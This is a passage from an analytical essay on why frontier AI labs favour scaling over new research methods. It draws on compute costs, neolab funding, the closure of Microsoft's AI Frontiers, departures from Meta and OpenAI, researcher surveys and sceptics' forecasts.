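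Chips also lose value as better ones arrive. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) notes that AI chips have historically become about 30% more cost-effective each year. At that pace, the chips on sale in four years will do the same work for about a third of the cost. An H100 on a one-year rental cost about $3 an hour in 2023 and a little over $2 during 2024. Prices can also rise, as chip rental prices did by about 30% in 2026 when demand exceeded supply. But whoever bears the risk of falling prices, whether the cloud company or a lab with a fixed-price contract, has good reason to put the chips to profitable use early.

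None of this ties a lab to the transformer specifically. Anthropic runs its models on Nvidia chips, Google's TPUs and Amazon's Trainium chips, so its engineers can evidently move software between different kinds of hardware. The contracts are a bigger obstacle to a method that needs very little compute or an unusual kind of chip, such as the 20-watt learning system that Sutton and Javed hope to build. A lab that switched to such a method would still be paying for data centres full of conventional chips.

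A lab with spare chips might be able to rent them to another company. SpaceX, which owns the frontier lab xAI, agreed in 2026 to rent Anthropic its whole Colossus 1 data centre and part of Colossus 2 for up to $15 billion a year. But it made that deal when demand for compute exceeded supply. A discovery that greatly reduced the compute needed for AI might also reduce what other companies would pay for spare chips, unless cheaper AI attracted enough new customers to use them. Lock-in is therefore a fairly convincing explanation of why labs need each new model to sell, but a weaker explanation of why they stay with one design.

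### What if money becomes scarcer?

Lenders had more reason to worry by the end of 2026. The Bank of England warned in November that borrowing for AI was adding to risks in the global financial system (Reuters, 2026, *Bank of England sees growing financial risks as AI borrowing surges*). The largest cloud companies were on track to issue more than $300 billion of bonds that year. Much of the money pays for data centres that OpenAI and Anthropic rent, so a lab that couldn't pay would hurt the companies that had borrowed counting on its rent. The PHLX index of chip makers' shares had already lost a quarter of its value over October and November, according to the financial news site 24/7 Wall St. (2026).

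Hutcheson (2026), in *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?*, takes Anthropic's expansion as a sign that financing is unlikely to be the first limit on the growth of frontier compute. Physical supply may still limit it. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI and Anthropic used 15 to 20% of the world's working AI compute at the end of 2025, so for a few years they can grow faster than the total supply by taking a larger share of it. After that, growing fourfold a year would require the world to more than double its spending on AI chips and data centres every year, starting from about $1 trillion. Epoch AI doesn't think this is feasible unless AI dramatically accelerates economic growth.

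The effect of a slowdown on research would depend on its cause. A lab might split its contracted compute equally between customers and R&D. If investors pulled back while customers still wanted more, any compute the lab moved from research to customers would bring in cash. The lab would probably first cut the experiments that would take longest to produce useful results, which puts exploratory research most at risk.

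If customers buy less than a lab expected, some of the chips it has already committed to paying for will sit idle. Running an extra experiment on them costs almost nothing, so even one that is unlikely to succeed may be worth trying. But the lab still has to pay its researchers, and it would be under pressure to assign them to work that brings customers back.

Refinement looks attractive in both cases. A method that halved the cost of serving customers would free 25 of the imaginary lab's 100 units for new customers or research. So if money became scarcer, labs would probably shift from ever larger training runs to refinement before they turned to exploration. They would be more likely to turn to exploration if refinements also stopped producing gains, which hadn't happened by the end of 2026.

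### The money going to neolabs

Investors have put plenty of money into unproven research ideas outside the frontier labs. Leonis Capital, a Silicon Valley venture firm, counts $94.3 billion invested in 119 neolabs since 2024, according to a Chinese translation of its report in 新浪科技's *当估值变成招聘工具* (2026). That is about as much as the two leading labs now spend on compute in a year. OpenAI's president testified that his company would spend $50 billion in 2026, and Anthropic's spending had reached a rate of nearly $40 billion a year.

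The total depends heavily on what counts as a neolab. Radical Ventures' *The Rise of the NeoLab* gives the smaller total, $40 billion, for just over 40 companies. Leonis includes many robot makers and Mistral, a French company that already sells language models. Both firms invest in start-ups and have an interest in making the category look important.

Established labs are still far ahead by valuation. *The Neolab Wild West* (Joshi, Faulkner and colleagues, 2026) puts the combined private valuation of AI research labs at about $1.68 trillion in June 2026. General-purpose frontier labs accounted for 93.6% of that, leaving around $108 billion for all the others. But the paper's frontier group includes Sutskever's company, Safe Superintelligence (SSI), which many people would consider the typical neolab.

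Leonis sorts its 119 companies by how expensive it is to test their idea and how quickly they could sell the result:

| Cost of testing | Time to sell | Labs | Share of money | Average per lab | Examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| High | Slow | 60 | 60% | $940 million | Superintelligence, general-purpose robots, world models, drug discovery |
| High | Fast | 24 | 30% | $1.2 billion | Frontier models, large coding models, military systems |
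| Low | Fast | 26 | 8% | $290 million | Small models, automated formal reasoning, image and video generation |
| Low | Slow | 9 | 2% | $210 million | Some AI for science, probabilistic methods, safety |

Only part of this $94.3 billion pays for the search for a replacement for the current recipe. A robot maker or a drug discovery company may well train a transformer on a new kind of data, and the 24 labs that could sell quickly include direct competitors of OpenAI and Anthropic. Still, if only a tenth of the money went to possible replacements, they would receive more than $9 billion, nearly twice OpenAI's entire R&D compute budget for 2024.

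### Can a neolab afford to compete?

SSI had raised $3 billion when Sutskever spoke to Patel, a small sum compared with the budgets of the largest labs. But Sutskever argued that those labs use much of their compute for inference and assign many of their researchers to product features, so the difference in what is left for research is much smaller than the totals suggest.

If SSI spent $1 billion a year on compute, an invented but generous figure, Epoch AI's data imply that OpenAI spent roughly 16 times as much on compute in 2025, and roughly 8 times as much on R&D compute alone. Sutskever is right that the gap shrinks when only R&D is counted, and it would shrink further if we could exclude product research. But a large gap remains unless OpenAI put only a small part of its R&D compute into exploration, and the two companies would have been equal if that part was an eighth.

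Absolute amounts are more encouraging for small labs. One percent of the compute OpenAI was using at the end of 2025 equalled about 17,000 H100s. At $2 an hour each, a start-up could rent that many for about $300 million a year. The average neolab in Leonis's count has raised enough to rent them for two and a half years if it spends nothing on staff, although the money is spread very unevenly among the labs. That much compute is plenty for inventing a method but too little for testing it at the full size of a frontier model.

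### Ideas, money and results

SSI announced "one goal and one product: a safe superintelligence" in June 2024. Kotite and Rosenberg recount in *Radical Reads* that it raised $1 billion within four months and, less than a year later, was valued at $32 billion without a public roadmap. Sutskever wants to find out why people generalise so much better than models do. SSI has kept its methods secret, so outsiders can't judge whether the money has bought any progress on that question.

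Yann LeCun, another pioneer of neural networks, left Meta and started AMI Labs, which works on world models. These models learn to predict how a situation will develop and how an action would affect it, so that a system can plan in the physical world. LeCun has long argued that a machine can't learn this by predicting text. Leonis puts AMI in the billion-dollar class and lists world models among the ideas that are expensive to test and slow to sell. Jeff Dean, who led much of Google's AI research, has since founded Discovery Loop. In September 2026 the company was still planning its fundraising and aimed to raise $1 billion at a valuation of about $10 billion, so investors were pricing it before it had time to produce much.

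Thinking Machines Lab raised $2 billion at a $12 billion valuation before it had released anything. Its first large model, Inkling, came out in July 2026 and refines existing methods, which the company may never have intended to replace. Its $2 billion is part of the neolab total, but it isn't much evidence of exploration.

Other start-ups that aimed for the frontier lost their teams to bigger companies. Leonis cites Inflection, Adept and Character as proof that a strong research team keeps its value even when its company can't survive alone. This limits investors' losses when an idea fails, but it also means that some researchers who left one large company end up working for another.

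The way neolabs raise money may encourage this drift. Leonis compares them with biotechnology companies, which also need years of funding before they have a product. A drug company's valuation changes when it completes a clinical trial, and the result is public. A neolab has no comparable milestone, so investors look at its founders, new recruits, compute contracts and tests that it shows them privately. Only 16 of the 119 labs disclose any revenue. According to Leonis, investor enthusiasm helps to justify the next increase in valuation. In late 2025, Thinking Machines reportedly sought a valuation of about $50 billion, four times its previous one, in a deal that fell through. Little public information about its research had changed since the previous valuation.

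A founder in that position needs to convince new investors, and a model's scores on familiar benchmarks are one of the few things investors can easily compare. Existing methods are the surest way to build a model that scores well. Some shareholders also gain when neolabs use a lot of compute. Nvidia has invested in 34 of the 119 companies, more than any venture firm, and it profits from their demand for chips even if their research fails.

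Some neolabs are still pursuing new methods. Oak Lab wants to build agents that learn continually, and Flapping Airplanes is looking for ways to learn from less data. It is too early to judge most of these companies by their lack of results, since GPT-3 came three years after the transformer paper. On the evidence so far, some exploration has moved outside the frontier labs, but the neolab that has most clearly delivered a large model used existing methods.

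The cost of testing an idea also affects who will fund it. Leonis calculates that if a lab now worth $32 billion needs $15 billion more and eventually becomes worth $100 billion, today's investors make only about 2.5 times their money. For a lab now worth $1 billion that needs $300 million more, they would make 87 times their money. Venture funds should therefore prefer ideas that are cheap to test, yet 90% of the money has gone to expensive ones, partly because governments, chip makers and very rich individuals have other reasons to invest. Leonis expects different kinds of investor to fund different kinds of neolab rather than abandon neolabs altogether. The nine labs whose ideas are cheap to test but slow to sell have received only 2% of the money, about $1.9 billion. Universities and charities have traditionally paid for this kind of research.

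## Insiders' accounts: research groups closed and researchers who left

People who worked at a lab sometimes reveal which ideas its managers turned down, information that its financial accounts don't include. Since late 2025, well-known researchers have left Microsoft, Meta and OpenAI complaining that it had become hard to pursue new methods there. Researchers who leave have a decision to justify and often a start-up to fund, while executives have very large budgets to defend. Statements that either side makes against its own interest therefore deserve the most weight.

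### The end of AI Frontiers at Microsoft

Microsoft Research founded a lab called AI Frontiers in October 2023. John Langford, a machine-learning researcher who has since left the company, helped organise it. In *The End of AI Frontiers*, Langford (2026) explains that after ChatGPT came out, a single researcher with a clever idea could no longer get far, because one person worked too slowly and couldn't build conventional models strong enough to compare the idea with. The lab brought together about 50 people to solve this problem, but it was often badly short of compute.

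Most of the lab's work was on AI agents. A few people in New York, including Langford, looked for new basic capabilities. They worked on an improved version of the Muon optimiser, a new training objective and a modified transformer.

In early September 2026, Microsoft moved the lab into Microsoft AI, a much larger division whose leaders had come from the start-up Inflection. Langford describes their philosophy as "scaling, and aggressively not research", with most of the effort going into data. He says he left because he couldn't get new methods used there, or even seriously considered. He didn't return to Microsoft Research because he doubted that his work would reach products from there either, and because he thought good work no longer protected a group from reorganisation.

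Langford concedes that bigger models make better predictions and that, for a business, returns to scale are "far more predictable than returns to research". This concession is probably the most reliable part of his account, because it supports the managers he criticises. It also agrees with the evidence from scaling laws.

Microsoft doesn't seem to have answered Langford directly. According to EconoTimes' *John Langford Says Microsoft AI Reorganization Clashed With His Research Priorities* (2026), the lab's web page said that the lab had joined Microsoft AI and would continue its research on agents and models. The page was last updated on 14 September, almost two months before Langford declared the lab over. Microsoft's *Announcing Copilot leadership update* also promised Microsoft AI the people and compute to achieve "the next set of research breakthroughs". The memo's goals for the division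 include cheaper operation, which the modified transformer was supposed to deliver.

### How good was the idea?

Langford writes that a variant of the full-bandwidth transformer might match a model of twice the size. *Full-bandwidth Transformer* (Wang, Cai and colleagues, 2026), which Langford co-wrote, describes the original design.

An ordinary transformer chooses each token by passing its calculations up through a stack of layers. The top layer outputs a long list of numbers called the hidden state, but only the chosen token goes back to the bottom of the stack. A token from a vocabulary of 100,000 carries at most about 17 bits of information. The model also stores results from lower layers, but at later steps only the layers above can read them.

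The new design also sends the hidden state back. The input for the next step is

$$u_t = (W^H h_{t-1}) \odot \sigma(W^G e_t)$$

where h is the previous hidden state and e is the list of numbers that represents the chosen token. The two W's are grids of learned weights. The function σ turns the token's numbers into values between 0 and 1, which then multiply the numbers from the hidden state, so the token controls how much of each one gets through. This adds less than 1% to the cost of generating a token.

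The new design is harder to train because it needs each hidden state before it can start the next step, whereas an ordinary transformer can process every token of a training text at once. Wang and colleagues approximate the loop by running the network over the whole text two or three times, feeding the hidden states from one pass into the next. They do this only in the last quarter of pretraining. When they trained with only one and two passes, the model became unstable if the loop ran for longer than it had in training. Using three passes for 3% of the training batches fixed this, though the team doesn't know exactly why three are enough.

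The table gives scores after the final stages of training. GSM8K and MATH-500 test mathematics, and HumanEval and MBPP test programming. The compute column shows pretraining tokens multiplied by the average number of passes.

| Model | Tokens | Compute, as tokens | GSM8K | MATH-500 | HumanEval | MBPP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 200 billion | 200 billion | 62.9 | 42.4 | 37.2 | 38.6 |
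| Full-bandwidth | 200 billion | 256 billion | 67.9 | 45.6 | 45.1 | 39.8 |
| Standard | 400 billion | 400 billion | 68.4 | 46.4 | 44.9 | 40.3 |
| Full-bandwidth | 400 billion | 600 billion | 70.7 | 49.0 | 46.4 | 41.4 |
| Standard | 1 trillion | 1 trillion | 70.1 | 47.4 | 50.0 | 41.9 |

The smaller full-bandwidth run comes within a point of the 400-billion-token standard model on every test, using 36% less pretraining compute. The saving falls to about a quarter when we include the later stages of training, in which the new model used three passes throughout.

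That is a good result for a refinement, but every model in the table has about a billion parameters, so it doesn't show that the design can match a model twice its size. For that claim, Langford relies on experiments by ByteDance, the Chinese company behind TikTok, with a related design called Recycler. *Attention Latent Feedback* (2026) cites ByteDance's report and several other studies of similar loops, so the idea has attracted interest elsewhere.

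The largest full-bandwidth run used roughly a three-thousandth of Inkling's pretraining compute, and the advantage might shrink in larger models, as the new optimisers' advantage did. The loop also complicates reinforcement learning (RL), because if one version of a model writes a solution and another version trains on it, the second has to reconstruct its own hidden states one token at a time. Wang and colleagues propose two shortcuts but haven't tested either in RL. A manager at a lab that depends on RL could reasonably have hesitated.

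But OpenAI spent about $8 billion on inference in 2025, so halving the cost would have saved it about $4 billion that year. Even a 10% chance of saving that much annually would be worth $400 million a year, slightly more than the estimated cost of GPT-4.5's final training run. The idea would deserve a serious test at a company of that size, although other promising refinements would need the same chips.

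The full-bandwidth transformer is a refinement by Sutskever's test, since it keeps the transformer and its training objective and mainly saves compute. Langford's experience is odd because a company that spends heavily on compute should want such savings. If his account is fair, Microsoft AI was passing over improvements to the existing recipe as well as risky searches for a replacement. Still, this is one person's view of about two months in one division, and a newly merged group may have had little time to consider anyone's ideas.

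### FAIR at Meta

Meta paid for exploratory research for more than a decade. Yann LeCun founded its Fundamental AI Research group, FAIR, in 2013, and later became the company's chief AI scientist. FAIR supported his work on world models even though he argued publicly that language models would never reach human-level intelligence.

In October 2025 Meta cut about 600 jobs from its AI division. The cuts affected FAIR and teams working on products and infrastructure, but spared TBD Lab, a new group of highly paid recruits building Meta's next large models. Alexandr Wang, the chief AI officer, told staff in a memo that a smaller team would need fewer conversations to reach a decision and that each person would have more responsibility.

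The cuts alone don't prove that Meta had turned against fundamental research, because Wang gave speed as the reason and product teams lost people too. Meta's decision to protect TBD Lab is better evidence of its priorities. Meta had fallen behind that year, after many developers found its Llama 4 models disappointing. Under March's theory, a company in that position would take more risks, but Meta spent its money on catching up, using methods that already worked for its rivals.

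LeCun announced in November that he would leave to start AMI Labs, with Meta as a partner. He said the technology would have uses in many industries, many of them outside Meta's business, a reason consistent with Nelson's work on basic research. He was blunter in January 2026, when he told the *Financial Times* that Meta's new recruits were completely committed to language models, which he considered a dead end on the way to superintelligence.

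By then he needed investors to believe this, but he had said much the same for years while Meta was paying him, so he didn't invent the argument to raise money. He could still be wrong about language models. FAIR's long history also shows that a large company can fund an alternative for years without adopting it.

### Jerry Tworek and OpenAI

The dispute at OpenAI was mostly about which research to fund. The Decoder's *OpenAI loses top AI researcher Jerry Tworek after seven years* describes Tworek as a member of the core group behind the reasoning models o1 and o3. He left in January 2026 to explore "types of research that are hard to do at OpenAI". Techmeme's *OpenAI VP of research Jerry Tworek is leaving, sources say* summarises a *Wired* report that OpenAI had sided with its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, in a disagreement over research direction.

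A few weeks later the *Financial Times*, citing ten current and former employees, reported that OpenAI was moving resources from long-term research to ChatGPT, according to TechBriefly's *OpenAI loses safety and economics leads to rivals amid ChatGPT pivot* (2026). The newspaper's sources said that Tworek had asked for more staff and compute to work on continual learning, and that OpenAI's leaders had refused. Pachocki reportedly thought the existing approach to language models was more promising. Other researchers who worked outside language models said they had received too little compute to show whether their ideas worked.

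Mark Chen, OpenAI's chief research officer, rejected this account. He told the newspaper that long-term, foundational research still received most of the company's compute and investment and included hundreds of projects that researchers had started themselves.

Chen's claim is plausible only if he was counting a lot of work on language models and reasoning as long-term research. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI divided its 2025 compute about equally between serving customers and R&D. Long-term research would therefore have needed nearly all the R&D compute if Chen meant most of the total, and over $4 billion worth if he meant most of the R&D half. If he was using such a broad definition, he and the newspaper's sources could both be right, because the sources were complaining about the treatment of other research.

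OpenAI's pretraining loss then fell sharply during 2026, so Pachocki's choice seems to have worked, at least in the short term, though nobody can know what Tworek would have achieved with the same resources.

Tworek also blames the way labs operate. In The Decoder's *OpenAI's former top researcher says Google caught up because OpenAI stumbled*, he argues that labs must always look strong to keep their users and justify the cost of their chips. Teams have narrow responsibilities, which makes it hard to start a project that cuts across them. He also thinks very high pay makes researchers cautious, because they don't want to risk their jobs on an idea that may fail. This adds to the economists' explanations because even if a lab would gain from a risky project, the researcher who would have to propose it might not.

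His view of RL carries some weight because he helped make it central to how labs now train models. In an interview after he left, he said that models still have no good way to learn from failure, and that he wouldn't call a system artificial general intelligence until it could get itself unstuck on a hard problem. He has since founded a company, Core Automation, to pursue a different approach, so he benefits if investors share his view.

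The departures reported at OpenAI had several causes. TechBriefly also lists Andrea Vallone, who had led safety research on how ChatGPT responds to distressed users and went to Anthropic, and Tom Cunningham, an economist who felt a growing tension between rigorous analysis and promoting the company. Neither was looking for a new way to train models, so counting them as losses to exploratory research would exaggerate the trend.

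In an earlier case, OpenAI pledged in July 2023 to give 20% of the compute it had secured by then to a team working on how to control AI much more intelligent than people. Sutskever and Jan Leike, who led the team, both left in May 2024, and OpenAI dissolved it. Leike wrote that the team had struggled to get compute and that safety had taken a back seat to "shiny products". He then joined Anthropic, a direct competitor, so he may not be impartial, but his complaint about compute is specific, and the 20% pledge makes it easier to check.

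Google reorganised its research without closing it. It merged its Google Brain group with DeepMind in April 2023, and a year later moved the teams that build models from Google Research to Google DeepMind. Google Research continued to work on other areas of computer science. The changes concentrated people and compute on the Gemini models, but they don't show how much exploratory work survived inside the larger group.

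### "More companies than ideas"

Ilya Sutskever told Patel in November 2025 that companies focus on scaling partly because they know that buying more data and compute will get them something from pretraining. If they instead tell their researchers to come up with something, they can't be sure of a result. He also thinks the word "scaling" itself had an influence, because people who heard it knew what to do next.

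Every company faced the same choice, so they all did the same thing. "Scaling sucked out all the air in the room", Sutskever said, leaving "more companies than ideas by quite a bit". He said that researchers in the 1990s had good ideas but computers too small to demonstrate them convincingly, whereas now there is enough compute to test most ideas but ideas have become scarce.

Langford's lab and the researchers at OpenAI say they had the opposite problem, with ideas they couldn't get enough compute to test. Both accounts make sense if the industry has plenty of compute but managers reserve most of it for the methods they trust. Sutskever partly agrees, since he thinks large labs spread their research compute too thinly. Labs would then need to change how they allocate their chips, because buying more would help only if some went to unproven ideas.

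Patel objected that the transformer became famous only after people had tested it with more and more compute. He asked how Sutskever's company, SSI, would recognise the next transformer if it had 50 ideas but lacked a frontier lab's resources. Sutskever replied that SSI has enough compute to convince itself and others that its approach is correct. Nobody outside SSI can check that because the approach is still secret.

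He also suggested that labs may overestimate how well their current methods work. People choose the tasks for RL training, and they often draw on the benchmarks on which they want a new model to do well. He compared the result to a student who practises competitive programming for 10,000 hours and beats one who practises for 100, but is the less capable programmer later in life. If he's right, a lab that judges its research by benchmark scores will keep favouring this kind of training and may not notice the weaknesses of its methods.

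His interview led many people to think he expected scaling to stop working. The Decoder's *Ilya Sutskever says a new learning paradigm is necessary* (2025) reports that he corrected them three days later, saying that the current approach would keep producing improvements but that "something important" would still be missing. The rapid progress of 2026 is consistent with this, but almost any other outcome would be too. He didn't specify a test that would show when labs had found the missing part.

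Sutskever raised money for SSI on the belief that the field needs new ideas, so he has a strong interest in saying so. But his explanation of why companies prefer a predictable recipe doesn't depend on his own research succeeding. Langford and many defenders of scaling give the same explanation.

### What the labs' leaders say

Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, said on the company's podcast in December 2025 that about half of its effort goes into scaling and half into innovation. He expects artificial general intelligence to need both. This is the clearest claim from any frontier lab that it doesn't favour scaling, and economic theory makes it believable for a company as large and varied as Google.

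However, the figure can't be checked, because Hassabis didn't say whether "effort" means people, compute or money, or whether "innovation" includes refinements such as better training data. If scaling means only final training runs, Google's even split looks unadventurous next to OpenAI, which spent about 90% of its R&D compute on everything else in 2024. If innovation means only the search for methods to replace the current ones, half would be an extraordinary amount. Hassabis probably meant something in between. He also has an incentive to emphasise innovation, because he needs to recruit researchers, and many of them want the freedom to try new things.

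Anthropic's leaders try less to appear balanced. Dario Amodei wrote an internal document in 2017, while at OpenAI, arguing that clever new techniques matter much less than a few basic factors, including compute, plenty of good and varied data, long training, and an objective that keeps working at larger scale. In February 2026 he said he still believed this. He also thought models might not need continual learning, because pretraining, RL and learning within a long conversation could be enough.

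Like LeCun, Amodei held his position long before he needed it to raise money. He also now runs a company with enormous compute contracts, and those contracts would look like a mistake if he changed his mind. His colleague Kaplan has said that algorithmic progress drove most recent gains, which doesn't contradict Amodei if most of those gains came from improving the existing method. Together they describe a lab that does a lot of research and sees little need to replace its main method.

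### Researchers who went the other way

People who are content with their lab's research rarely write essays about it. We also seldom hear about rejected ideas that would have failed. Accounts of departures therefore make labs look more hostile to good ideas than they are.

Some researchers have moved back to the large labs. *Wave of defections from former OpenAI CTO Mira Murati’s $12 billion startup* (Kahn and Goldman, 2026) reports that several important employees of Thinking Machines Lab returned to OpenAI in the same month that Tworek left. People change jobs for many reasons, but these researchers had tried a start-up and still chose OpenAI while others were leaving.

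Noam Shazeer, one of the transformer's inventors, had a different complaint about Google. He thought it was too slow to turn its research into a product. He left in 2021 after the company refused to release a chatbot he had helped build, and co-founded Character to make one. Google brought him back in 2024, in a deal reportedly worth $2.7 billion, and made him one of Gemini's leaders.

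## Surveys, publications and forecasts: what researchers believe and work on

In early 2025, most researchers who answered a well-known survey doubted that scaling would lead to human-level AI. Their doubts count against the explanation that labs favour scaling because it plainly works best, since if it did, people with no stake in the labs would mostly agree with the strategy. But the survey question was vague, and AI has since solved mathematical problems that many sceptics thought would take a new kind of system.

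### The AAAI survey

The Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), one of the field's main scholarly societies, published a report on the future of AI research in March 2025. A panel of 24 experienced researchers led it, and the society also surveyed its wider community. Of those who answered the relevant question, 76% thought that "scaling up current AI approaches" was unlikely or very unlikely to produce artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that can do most intellectual work as well as people can. Fortune (2025) took this as support for Yann LeCun, who had said a month earlier that nobody would reach human-level AI just by scaling up language models.

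AAAI (2025) reports that 475 people took part in its survey. About 67% worked mainly in academia and 19% in corporate research, roughly a fifth were students, and just over half were in North America. They could choose which topics to answer questions on. About 55% answered the questions on reasoning, 36% those for the chapter *AI Perception vs. Reality*, and 31% those on robots and other embodied AI. If between 31% and 55% also answered the AGI questions, the 76% represents about 110 to 200 people, who chose to answer because the topic interested them.

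"Current approaches" could mean pretraining alone, or everything the labs were doing by then, including reinforcement learning and giving models tools. Someone who expected labs to reach AGI by scaling and refining together could still answer "unlikely" if they took the question to be about scaling alone. No frontier lab was relying on scaling alone, so that answer wouldn't be a criticism of what the labs were doing. The panel worked between summer 2024 and spring 2025, and o1 came out in the middle of that period, which makes the phrase even less clear.

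Responses to another question suggest that many respondents did object to the existing methods themselves. About 62% thought that symbolic techniques, which use explicit rules and logic, would have to make up at least half of any system that reasoned as well as a person. According to The Decoder, the report also listed specific weaknesses, including poor long-term planning, no continual learning, and no humanlike structured memory of past events.

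Academics aren't neutral judges either, because much of their research would matter less if scaling were enough, while lab employees would lose out if it weren't. Even if the respondents are right about AGI, the labs may not have made a bad investment, since a model that writes software well is worth a lot of money without being generally intelligent.

### Later surveys asked different questions

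In the largest survey published in 2026, *What are AI researchers worried about?*, O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues (2026) analysed responses collected from 4,260 researchers in June and July 2024. They asked about risks, benefits and responsibilities rather than scaling. They avoided asking for forecasts because they think forecasting surveys treat researchers as having privileged knowledge of the future and hide how uncertain and divided researchers are.

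The wording of a forecasting question can change the answer by decades. In a 2023 survey of 2,778 AI researchers, those asked when machines would do every task better and more cheaply than people gave a median forecast of a 50% chance by 2047. For those asked when machines could fully automate every occupation, the answer was 2116. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) points out that AI experts have no track record of predicting AGI by which to judge their forecasts.

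The closest thing to an update comes from the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), which surveys the same experts repeatedly. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports the April and May 2026 round. The median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that AGI exists, and expected that to happen around 2050 if it did. To count as AGI, a system must outperform a 90th-percentile professional on at least 90% of the useful tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation, at no more than five times the cost of human labour. These forecasts don't show which method the experts expect to produce AGI, so we can't use them to tell whether the 76% would be lower today.

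Expert forecasts have underestimated short-term progress. LEAP asked how long METR's time horizon would be by the end of 2026, at 80% reliability rather than the usual 50%. It was 1.5 hours when the survey opened, and the median expert predicted 3.4 hours. On 8 May, with the survey still open, METR reported that an Anthropic model had reached 3.1 hours.

### What researchers publish

Publication counts show what researchers work on, whatever they believe. Klinger and colleagues (2020), in *A narrowing of AI research?*, sorted preprints, papers that researchers post online before peer review, by topic and tracked how varied the topics were. One of their measures was Rao–Stirling diversity:

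$$D = \sum_{i \neq j} p_i\, p_j\, d_{ij}$$

Here p is the share of research on a topic and d is how different two topics are, from 0 to 1. In an invented example, a field split evenly between neural networks and logic, with a difference of 1, scores 0.5. If neural networks grow to 90% of the work, the score falls to 0.18. If the field is instead split evenly between two similar kinds of neural network, with a difference of 0.2, it scores 0.1. A field can therefore become less diverse while growing very quickly.

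The diversity of AI research topics rose while deep learning was spreading to new uses, then stagnated and perhaps started to decline. Company researchers focused more narrowly on subjects such as language, computer vision and information retrieval, as did elite American universities that work closely with companies. Klinger and colleagues therefore suggest that smaller institutions help to keep the field varied.

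These results predate ChatGPT, so they can't show how the commercial race affected research. They also measure topics better than methods. If people working on vision, proteins and robots all switched to transformers, the range of methods would shrink while the range of topics stayed the same.

Companies also have more influence than their share of papers would suggest. *Who is leading in AI?* (2023) cites a later version of the Klinger study, in which articles with company authors received about twice as many citations as others. *The growing influence of industry in AI research* (Ahmed, Wahed and Thompson, 2023) reports that nearly 70% of new AI PhDs went into industry in 2020, compared with 21% in 2004. It also reports that the share of papers at leading conferences with at least one industry author rose from 22% to 38% over two decades, while industry's share of the largest models rose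 from 11% in 2010 to 96% in 2021.

Stanford University's *AI Index Report 2025* found that companies produced nearly 90% of the notable models of 2024, up from 60% the year before, but that universities were still the biggest source of highly cited research. Counting models favours organisations that can pay for training runs, so it is a poor guide to who has the new ideas.

None of these counts include work that labs keep secret. OpenAI's report on GPT-4 left out the model's size, design, training data and compute, citing competition and safety. In April 2025 the *Financial Times* reported that Google DeepMind had introduced tougher reviews and a six-month delay for papers on generative AI that it considered strategic. One of its researchers told the newspaper that they couldn't imagine the company releasing the transformer papers now. Arrow's theory would lead us to expect this sort of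 secrecy. It also means that labs could publish less exploratory work without doing less of it.

### Chips that suit some ideas

Even a published idea may fail because no available chip runs it well. *The Hardware Lottery* (Hooker, 2020) is named for cases in which an idea wins because it suits the existing hardware and software rather than because it is better than the alternatives.

Neural networks were at a disadvantage for decades because ordinary processors handle only a few operations at a time, while a neural network needs enormous numbers of simple multiplications, most of which can run in parallel. In Hooker's example, Google used 16,000 processor cores in 2012 to train a network that could recognise cats. A year later, another team did the same with two ordinary cores and four GPUs, which manufacturers had developed for video games. Researchers who judged neural networks by how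 they ran on ordinary processors would have thought them impractical.

Hooker worries that specialised AI chips now make it more expensive to try anything unusual, which fits the lock-in explanation. The transformer has certainly benefited from its fit with existing hardware, because it can process a whole training text at once and keep a GPU busy, whereas an LSTM has to take the tokens in order. But hardware wasn't the only reason the transformer succeeded. Gundlach and colleagues compared the two designs by the number of operations they needed rather than the time they took, and the transformer still needed far fewer at large scale.

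*Beyond Moore's Law* (2025) acknowledges that the same mechanism can speed up research by concentrating it on ideas that people can test immediately. It gives text diffusion as an example of an approach that could lose out, because it lacks efficient hardware even though it might prove better in the long run. Researchers also have some influence over which hardware gets built. *First Tragedy, then Parse* (2023) recommends writing algorithms for chips that aren't yet widely available, which would give manufacturers a reason to build them. A university group can do that, but a chip maker will probably respond more to a customer that is about to order a million chips, and Google designs its own.

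Defenders of university research reply, with good evidence, that it doesn't take 10,000 chips to do important work. FlashAttention came out of a Stanford group, and a 2020 paper from Berkeley turned diffusion into a leading way to generate images. Much of the research into why language models improve also uses small networks.

Still, Neil Thompson, who worked on the industry study, told MIT Sloan that academics are getting priced out. Besides money for chips, training a large model takes engineers who can split it across many machines and restart the run when a machine fails, and few university groups employ them. Universities can therefore rarely test a new method at full size, so the labs decide which outside ideas get a serious trial.

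### What sceptics predicted, and what happened

Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and long-standing critic of deep learning, wrote in November 2024 that language models had reached diminishing returns. On 1 January 2025 he published 25 predictions for the year. He expected no AGI, modest or non-existent profits from AI models, and a lot of hype about AI agents that would be far from reliable. With less confidence, he predicted that there might be no model that was much better at everything, and that labs might instead produce more models like o1, which were good where high-quality synthetic data was available but only slightly better than GPT-4 elsewhere. After GPT-5 disappointed many users at its launch that August, he argued in *The New York Times* that the field should stop relying so heavily on scaling and try other ideas, including systems that combine neural networks with symbolic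 reasoning.

Marcus's predictions for 2025 were fairly good. No lab had AGI by the end of the year, and he was right that the biggest gains would come where synthetic data and checkable answers were plentiful. His claim about diminishing returns did much worse. The speed-up that Epoch AI measured began in April 2024, seven months before he made that claim.

Mathematics is a clearer test because forecasters gave both numbers and reasons. LEAP's *Wave 2* (2025) asked 277 experts in August and September 2025 about the Millennium Prize Problems, seven famous questions that each carry a $1 million prize. Mathematicians had solved only one in 25 years. The median expert gave AI a 10% chance of solving another, or substantially helping to solve one, by 2027, a 20% chance by 2030 and a 60% chance by 2040.

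Many pessimists said current language models were the wrong kind of system. Several thought the job needed "entirely new architectures", and one specialist wrote that AI at the time didn't seem capable of such creative mathematics. Most optimists expected incremental improvements to language models to be enough, especially with help from human mathematicians and tools such as Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step of a proof.

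OpenAI released a solution to one of the problems, on the Navier–Stokes equations of fluid flow, in September 2026. On 20 November, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced that he and Claude had proved the Riemann hypothesis, a 167-year-old conjecture closely tied to how the prime numbers are distributed. Williams (2026) reports in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem* that the proof has 17 million lines of Lean, and that independent mathematicians announced the next day that several proof checkers had accepted all of it.

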